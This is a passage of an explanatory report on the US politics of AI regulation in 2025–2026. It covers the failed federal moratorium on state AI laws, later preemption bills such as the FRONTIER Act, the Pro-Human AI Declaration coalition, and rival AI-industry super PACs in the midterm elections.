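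State officials objected almost at once. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland senator, and Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia delegate, led a coalition of Democratic state lawmakers who cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Maldonado also called the ban's ten-year length "outsized for the speed at which technology evolves." On May 16, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban. The House passed the budget bill by one vote six days later. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she would have voted no if she had known the ban was in it.

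In the Senate, the ban had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it to require any state that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, let this version stand. Opponents warned that it might also put money from the existing $42 billion broadband program at risk.

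Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders on June 27 to drop the provision. Removing it would take only a simple majority, so the 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed four Republican votes.

Cruz tried to win back Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with a compromise that cut the suspension to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have claimed that almost any law that cost it money did so. Cantwell called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove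 any moratorium. In the committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, she called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). It passed 99-1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep the moratorium.

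### Why 99 senators voted the same way

The opposition was smaller than the vote total suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, he was going to lose, and Republicans who liked the idea had little reason to go on record against parents and governors. A better measure of the opposition is the four or so Republicans who were ready to break with their leaders while the outcome was still open.

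The opponents also had different reasons, which matter because each reason leads to a different view of later proposals.

Some Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights, and Republican governors and attorneys general had their states' AI laws to defend. This objection applies to nearly any federal law that bars stricter state rules, however good the federal rules are.

Child safety concerned members of both parties. Parents, school districts and states were already suing social media companies over products they considered addictive, and Cantwell argued that the compromise would let Meta and TikTok escape these lawsuits. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass online protections for children before it stopped states from passing their own. Senators with this concern can accept preemption that exempts state child-protection laws.

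Artists had a narrower interest in keeping state laws that protect their voices. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission. Hawley also raised artists' rights. Exempting such laws from a federal override would meet this objection, provided the exemption had no clause that let companies get around it.

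Distrust of technology firms united Hawley with progressives. Both saw overriding state AI laws as a gift to companies that had done nothing in return. They might accept a national rule, but only if it imposed serious duties on those companies.

The last reason was the budget procedure. Some senators dislike pushing policy through in a tax and spending bill, and senators from rural states did not want to put broadband money at risk. That objection would not apply to an ordinary bill.

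Blackburn's later conduct supports this reading. In March 2026 she released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act that would preempt state laws conflicting with its provisions, in order "to solve the patchwork of state laws", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. She had objected to the 2025 ban's effect on particular state laws, but she was willing to replace others. So not all 99 senators who voted against the ban wanted to leave AI to the states.

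### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in the autumn of 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. Some Republicans wanted to let states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The leaders could not find language that enough members would accept, and they left the block out in early December.

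Trump then acted alone. His executive order of December 11, 2025, could not override a state law by itself, since a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that. It told federal officials to put pressure on the states:

1. The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
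2. The Commerce Department was to list, within 90 days, the state AI laws it considered onerous.
3. States with laws on that list were to lose access to some remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.
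5. Two White House advisers were to write a proposal for Congress.

Section 8, which covers the proposal for Congress, bars the advisers from asking Congress to override state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, and on how a state government buys and uses AI. The president's staff may add other exceptions. The exceptions reflect the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but they do not mention artists. They limit only what the advisers could recommend, so Section 8 does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

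Six days after the order, Markey introduced a bill to defend state authority over AI. Quiver Quantitative's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025) lists 11 sponsors, all from the Democratic side, including Klobuchar, Schiff and Sanders. Fifty-two Republicans had voted in July to protect state AI laws, but none sponsored this bill. Some may never have been asked, but it is also easier for a Republican to oppose a clause in a long bill than an order signed by a Republican president.

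In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. Under the proposal, states would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI in policing and schools, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

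The recommendation was easier to defend than the 2025 ban because it separated how a company builds a model from how people use it. It was vaguer about the national standard that would replace state rules on development.

Cantwell was already working on a less confrontational bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would write the government's AI testing center into law, create testbeds with the national laboratories and fund prize competitions. They first introduced it in 2024 with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. It cleared the Commerce Committee that year but was left out of the defense bill after a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Cantwell and Young support a uniform federal standard, but their bill starts by building the government's ability to test AI.

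### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft was the first detailed attempt by members of both parties to offer federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. It incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including Cantwell and Young's, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

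Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a safety framework. The framework would have had to state the point at which they would consider a model a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

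In return, states would have lost control over AI development for three years. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have overridden the three state frontier laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office said the frontier laws would be "federalized", because state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. But state legislatures could no longer have changed the rules, so for them the effect would have been much the same.

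Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" that turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed to stronger state laws on child safety and consumer protection.

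Obernolte and Trahan could answer that the draft left laws on the use of AI alone, but use is hard to separate from development. Suppose a state forbids companion chatbots to encourage self-harm. That sounds like a rule about use, but a company may be able to comply only by training its model differently. The company could then argue that the state was regulating development, and a court might suspend the law while it decided the case.

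The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption. Unions have a practical reason to protect state power because they have come closest to winning rules on automation in the states, such as California's bill on driverless trucks. A three-year freeze on part of that power would be a loss for them even if that part had little to do with jobs, because Congress could later extend or widen the freeze.

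House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the commission, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, did not consider the text even a basis for talks. Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. He also said the commission would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, for when Democrats controlled the House.

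That timetable helps explain the rejection, because Democrats who expected to win in November could hope for better terms by waiting. Lieu was still willing to work with Republicans, and he wrote the kill switch bill with one the following month.

The draft did no better with Republican leaders. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supports preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

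LawAI, a legal research institute, was a more sympathetic critic. It called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction in July.

### The FRONTIER Act

They introduced the new bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

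| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
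| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization, with reports at least every six months |

A start-up that has spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report an escaped model but would not need a safety framework.

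In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while in the continuing assessment a verification organization judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but it is a natural way to apply the test. It shows why some people find the test too lenient, since the public bears the damage and the company earns much of the benefit.

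The Commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground. That clause would protect companies from improvised orders, and Democrats who call Trump's handling of new models chaotic might welcome it. It could also conflict with Lieu's kill switch bill, which would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security.

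The July bill differed from the June draft in several other ways:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws that specifically regulate AI development | Laws on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
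| Money for the agency in charge | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No general funding |

The July bill's sponsors had made its preemption of state laws narrower and permanent. The section on state laws contains no expiry date, although in September Roll Call was still describing the preemption as lasting three years.

The narrowing won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, according to Trahan's office. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He liked that licensed organizations would judge each company's framework, so standards could change along with the models and Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law.

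The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* considered the whistleblower protections the best part of the June draft. It pointed out that the July bill would let any employee report an incident confidentially but would not stop the company from firing them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* noted that the bill gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary without setting up or funding an office, or making it easier to hire technical experts.

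### Gaps in the July preemption clause

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected most strongly to the timing. The bill would override state laws as soon as it took effect, but the federal system replacing them would take years to build.

Under the bill's deadlines, the under secretary would have 180 days to create the channel through which companies report incidents. Until then, developers would have no federal channel for reports, and states could no longer require them to report. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The rules for licensing verification organizations would also take up to 180 days, and the largest companies would have a year after the first license was issued to sign up with one. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, the first mandatory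 assessment might not have begun until the second half of 2028, by which time many new frontier models would have appeared.

Some supporters of the bill also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, as statements collected by Capitol Releases show.

ARI also feared, with reason, that courts would read the clause too broadly. The sections on disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risks, but the section on incident reports covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation". The clause might therefore block a state law requiring developers to report when a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, even though such a failure would fall far short of the bill's definition of catastrophic. The bill does protect states' power to regulate those who use AI, such as hospitals, but this protection does not cover state rules that impose duties on developers.

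Another problem is that the preemption would cover more companies than the federal duties. It would apply to any company that builds an AI model, while only large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo audits. The $3 billion start-up would therefore not have those duties under federal law, and states could not impose them.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer than the bill's 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that developer under the federal rules, and states would have to wait for Congress to act.

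States would keep some role. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue to enforce the federal requirements. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. An administration that wanted to treat a company leniently could take over a case and settle it cheaply.

### Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed a revision that made the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed and added corrective orders, which would direct a developer to fix a problem. A federal minimum would resolve most of the objections above, because New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their own laws if federal auditors were late or an under secretary was lax.

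Corrective orders would fill another gap in the July bill. A verification organization could recommend changes, but the Commerce secretary could restrict a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. A company with serious but less urgent problems had to explain what it planned to do, but could then do very little.

The revision gives up what attracted many Republicans and companies to a federal bill. It would add a federal standard without removing any state rules, so developers would also have to meet any stricter state standard. Trahan could accept that more easily than Obernolte, whose party's leaders want preemption.

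Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who helped found the House AI safety caucus, has offered an alternative with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Their SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which makes it easier to support, because the fights over the June and July texts were about exactly which state laws to override, for how long, and starting when. The sponsors will face the same questions once they write a bill.

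### The Thune-Klobuchar talks and Cantwell's conditions

The Senate negotiated separately. On July 30 Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). The bill would at least reach the floor, since Thune largely controls the schedule as majority leader. It built on an earlier one with lighter requirements for companies, which the two had moved through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, when AI alarmed fewer people.

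Klobuchar cosponsored Markey's bill defending state power in December 2025, but by September 2026 she was negotiating a text that would override state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties. The two positions are compatible if she thinks those duties justify overriding state laws. Many Democrats would want to see the text before deciding whether they do.

Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, though she had given comments earlier. In the second week of September she aired her concerns on X, and Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators still disagreed about how far the bill should go. Cantwell, who had ruled out overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, told the Senate a few days later that she wanted strong standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people".

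John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said that week that he did not think an agreement was close enough for a vote. By the end of the month, Cruz had conceded that the talks had stalled.

Cantwell's terms matter more after the election because she is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January. The FRONTIER Act meets some of them, with independent auditors and penalties. But its verification organizations mostly judge a company's safety plan and controls, and do not have to test each model before release. Cantwell could reasonably call that weaker than independent testing.

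### The best case for one national rule

Developers train a frontier model once and release it everywhere, so one state's rules on training or testing affect people in every state, and the strictest large state effectively regulates for the whole country. California's legislature may decide how companies test the models Ohioans use, although Ohioans can't vote for its members. Congress is the legislature accountable to everyone affected by rules on development.

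The federal government is also better equipped to handle the worst risks. It employs people who know how nuclear and biological weapons work, and it has intelligence on what foreign hackers are trying to steal. Illinois can require an audit, but it cannot give the auditor classified information or negotiate with China. No state can halt the use of a dangerous model nationwide as directly as the Commerce secretary could under the FRONTIER Act.

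Fifty legislatures may also pass conflicting laws. One state might order developers to publish detailed results of tests of what their models know about weapons, while another forbids publication because the results would help terrorists. Even if the laws didn't conflict, companies would spend safety engineers' time on overlapping reports.

This argument is good for rules on developing frontier models but much weaker for the 2025 moratorium, which offered no national rule and would have covered state laws on how employers, landlords and insurers use AI.

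### The best case for state authority

The country's only frontier AI safety laws are state laws. Carson argued that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on protections against technology companies. Preemption would replace existing rules with ones that depend on a future agency, its budget and its willingness to act. For the next two years, that agency would answer to a president who has called the danger from AI a hoax.

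The current state laws also cause companies less trouble than the word "patchwork" suggests. The three frontier AI laws cover mostly the same companies and require mostly the same documents. A company that reports a serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Companies' strongest complaint is that states might later pass laws that conflict.

States can also test rules that Congress may copy. The July bill's 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its yearly outside audits resemble those of Illinois. If a federal ceiling had been in place two years earlier, Congress would have had neither example. Models are improving so quickly that any statute written in 2027 will contain mistakes, and under a permanent ceiling only Congress could correct them.

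The case for state laws also has a weakness. An auditor in Illinois may find a serious danger in a model but have no authority outside the state to stop it. Someone who takes loss of control over AI seriously should want a federal power to intervene, and may have to accept some preemption of state laws to get it.

The cases for and against overriding state laws conflict less than the political dispute suggests. Congress could override only state rules on frontier development, wait until federal auditors and reporting channels were working, and set an end date so that it had to review the decision. Developers would lose little by waiting, since they will have to obey the state laws in the meantime. A developer that wants a single strong standard should be able to accept those terms, so one that refuses probably wants a gap between the end of the state rules and the start of the federal ones.

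## Campaign money and advocacy groups

In 2026, advocacy groups united unions, churches and parents' organizations behind one set of demands for AI. Investors and AI executives funded super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. The advocates and the super PACs both worked with Republicans and Democrats, but neither could stay out of the contest between the parties.

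### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, the day after Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke back to back at the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington hotel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, organized the event. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

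Sanders and Bannon both wanted to rein in AI companies, but they disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. A technology blockade would probably make China less willing to cooperate on a treaty, though a negotiator could offer to lift the blockade as part of a deal.

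They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders was about to introduce his bill with Greg Casar, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long. He said, "This is going to have to be executive action," although the president had just dismissed the matter.

Other speakers came from Congress, the unions and the churches. Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican and a leader of the House Freedom Caucus, appeared on the same program as Casar and Richard Blumenthal. The next day, Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

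Sanders and the union leaders drew criticism from the far left for sharing a stage with Bannon. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused them of legitimizing fascists and pointed out that Amy Kremer, whose group organized the January 6, 2021 rally in Washington, also spoke. It also objected that the institute had taken $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021. The site opposes the Democratic Party as a whole, so it is a poor guide to what most Democrats thought, but the donations are awkward for a movement that campaigns against billionaires.

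### What the 33 principles cover and omit

The Assembly grew out of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published in March. The declaration came out of a January meeting in a New Orleans hotel, which about 90 people attended without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Conservative academics and church leaders sat beside union officials and people who had once tried to draft Sanders to run for president. The declaration's signers now include 313 organizations and 908 people, among them Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

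The declaration sets out 33 principles under five themes:

1. Keeping humans in charge. Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. Powerful systems need an off-switch and must not improve themselves autonomously.
2. Avoiding concentration of power. There should be no AI monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight.
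3. Protecting the human experience. Companies must test chatbots for harms such as suicidal thoughts before release, and must not exploit children's emotional attachment.
4. Human agency and liberty. AI systems should not become legal persons, and people should control their data.
5. Responsibility for AI companies. Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

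Some of these are stricter than anything Congress is likely to pass soon. The ban on autonomous self-improvement is close to the "skinny bill" that Casar wants Republicans to vote for, and Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck have already endorsed it. The declaration is milder than the Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence, because its prohibition ends if scientists and the public become convinced.

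The omissions matter as much. None of the 33 principles covers these subjects:

- whether Congress should override state AI laws
- China, whether through a treaty or export controls
- data centers and their cost to households
- layoffs, retraining or union bargaining

The first omission is the most important, because bills in Congress keep failing over preemption. A signer could argue that the principle against exempting AI companies from oversight rules out a moratorium on state laws, but that principle would not settle whether to give up state rules in exchange for federal ones.

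The declaration mentions jobs mainly in its preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people. One principle calls for democratic support before AI transforms work, and another calls for companies to share AI's benefits. The research and policy arm of the AFL-CIO said it supported the declaration's spirit and attached a list of eight policies, beginning with stronger labor rights and collective bargaining. Republicans could sign the main text without endorsing any of those policies.

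Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reported that 83 percent of respondents in its own poll agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The poll statement mentioned no tradeoff, and support for caution falls when a question mentions one. The declaration still goes further than the pseudo-consensus of state legislatures, because criminal penalties for executives would be a substantial demand.

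### Unions, churches and parents

Unions supply the coalition with members, money and close ties to Democrats. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke at the Assembly, as did Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO. Weingarten told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that elected officials should give safety the same importance as innovation. She hoped Democrats would say so and that it would "turn the tide" in the election. Sanders has also appeared with union leaders to warn of job losses, and he wants a moratorium on building data centers, according to Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. If unions make AI a reason to vote Democratic, Republicans will find it harder to work with them on the issue.

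Churches give conservatives a religious reason, unrelated to economic regulation, to support AI rules. Roy told the Assembly that "God gave us dominion over this planet". Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the declaration, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, was on the Assembly's program. Pope Leo XIV has devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). This is much more explicitly religious than the word "stewardship" in Nathaniel Moran's remarks on his kill switch bill. But a religious objection to machines that replace friends, family or human judgment does not imply any particular rule about testing frontier models.

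The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that the institute's allies do not all share its fear that AI could escape human control. Bannon, Beck, Sanders and Ralph Nader oppose the same companies, and Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the paper that AI was the only issue on which the four were "fighting for the same thing".

Parents have the most specific demands. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in return for a good Kids Online Safety Act, a long-delayed bill on social media. That refusal matters because pairing preemption with protections for children is a natural way to win votes for it, as Ted Cruz tried to do in his failed 2025 deal with Blackburn.

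The coalition has been most effective at blocking proposals, which its members can oppose together even when they disagree about China, unions and data centers. In November 2025 more than 250 organizations, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, asked Congress to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Congress left the ban out, though Republican leaders' failure to agree on wording probably mattered as well.

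Their campaigns have tended to separate again after the conference. The Assembly launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organizations to work on the state legislative sessions that begin in January. But Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on October 20, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, and none is a prominent conservative group. Kremer's organization, Humans First, meanwhile planned a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Separate campaigns let each side speak to its own voters, but they do little to show a Republican senator that both sides want the same law.

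### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future started in August 2025, and its rival, Public First, followed some months later. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
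| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and more transparency |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

Leading the Future most wants to end state AI rules like those of California and New York, and it has spent money against legislators who write them. It does not oppose every federal law. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that getting the regulatory structure right was urgent because the technology was still in its "early innings".

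Leading the Future has raised far more than safety groups, but accounts of how much vary. The group and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, WYSU's report, which drew on federal filings for its spending figures, put the sum at more than $75 million. The larger figure covers affiliated groups and may include pledges, so it is best to treat it as the network's own estimate.

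Anthropic barred the nonprofit, Public First Action, from spending the company's money on elections, Sledge reported. The restriction may have little effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can put more of its other donors' money into campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed New York candidate Alex Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

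*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, as saying the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That is a problem for the pro-regulation alliance because one of the 33 principles says AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. The principle applies to Anthropic's support for safety candidates as much as to Brockman's support for their opponents. At the Assembly, Sanders asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who want "serious guardrails". His request covered only one side of the industry, though people who fear regulatory capture distrust both.

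Smaller committees add to the total. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California. Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers, had about $400,000 at midyear.

### Why an industry funds both parties

The networks copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a large fund, used it against candidates who favored strict regulation, and supported friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. Other members of Congress could see what had happened to the targets of its attack ads.

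The first reason to give to both parties is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry that wants a law needs senators from both. Control of Congress also changes. Donors who had given only to Republicans would have few allies among the committee chairs who take over in January 2027.

Second, most seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who holds them. In a heavily Democratic district, an industry can influence the choice only by helping one Democrat against another. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean beat opponents to her left in an Illinois Democratic primary, and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, according to Fox News. Separate arms with different names let it do both without asking Democratic voters to trust a group that elects Republicans. Public First has done the same, spending $1.6 million to help Representative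 Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and backing Republicans in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

The third reason is that AI splits both parties, whereas on taxes a business group's friends and opponents mostly divide by party. The networks can therefore try to strengthen their own side within each party and keep either party from adopting the other position as doctrine. Direct gifts also go to both parties. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Speaker Mike Johnson's campaign and $104,300 to that of the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of White's tracking project.

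Super PACs also rarely have to defend AI to voters. Fortune (2026) reported that their advertisements in the March Illinois primaries seldom mentioned the industries that paid for them. An advertisement about crime or health care can elect a member of Congress friendly to the industry as effectively as one about preemption, but the result is then no evidence of what voters think about AI.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

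The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he finished second to Micah Lasher, according to Stan.

Published totals differ:

- Sledge counted $21.3 million by the two networks, using federal campaign finance records.
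- Stan's two figures add up to about $23 million.
- Fortune (2026) put the spending at $27 million three days after the vote.

Rounding, filing dates or the choice of committees could explain the small gap between the first two figures. The larger figure may include other groups with AI money. The two networks appear to have spent between $21 million and $23 million, most of it for Bores. By Sledge's figures, Bores accounted for 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries.

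Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and no AI company spent heavily to elect him, so the defeat of Bores, an author of a state AI law, was not a clear victory for the industry. Lasher said of the two AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If he votes as he campaigned, he may vote on an AI bill much as Bores would have. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost, so the race is weak evidence that money from either side decides such contests.

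Leading the Future may still have gained something, because state legislators considering a run for Congress now know that writing a frontier AI law can bring $8 million of attacks. That will deter some of them, but others may notice that the attacks made Bores nationally known and brought him $15 million in support. They may also notice that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who defied AI money, won his primary on the same day, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

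### Separating AI money from crypto money

Many reports of the November results combine crypto and AI. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries' super PACs had spent $250 million and that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. She later put crypto's share at about $170 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so together the two account for nearly all of the $250 million.

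Duong (2026) pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given heavily to both the crypto group Fairshake and the AI group Leading the Future. But the two groups want different laws, and their election results need to be judged separately. Of the $74.7 million that White counted on the losing side of the competitive races, crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from winning the Ohio Senate seat, so that defeat is not evidence about the influence of AI money.

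Nine of White's 12 races drew AI money. The table lists only that money, including some that groups spent in the primaries for the same seats.

| Race | AI super PAC money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Democrat |
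| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); $612,000 against her | Democrat |
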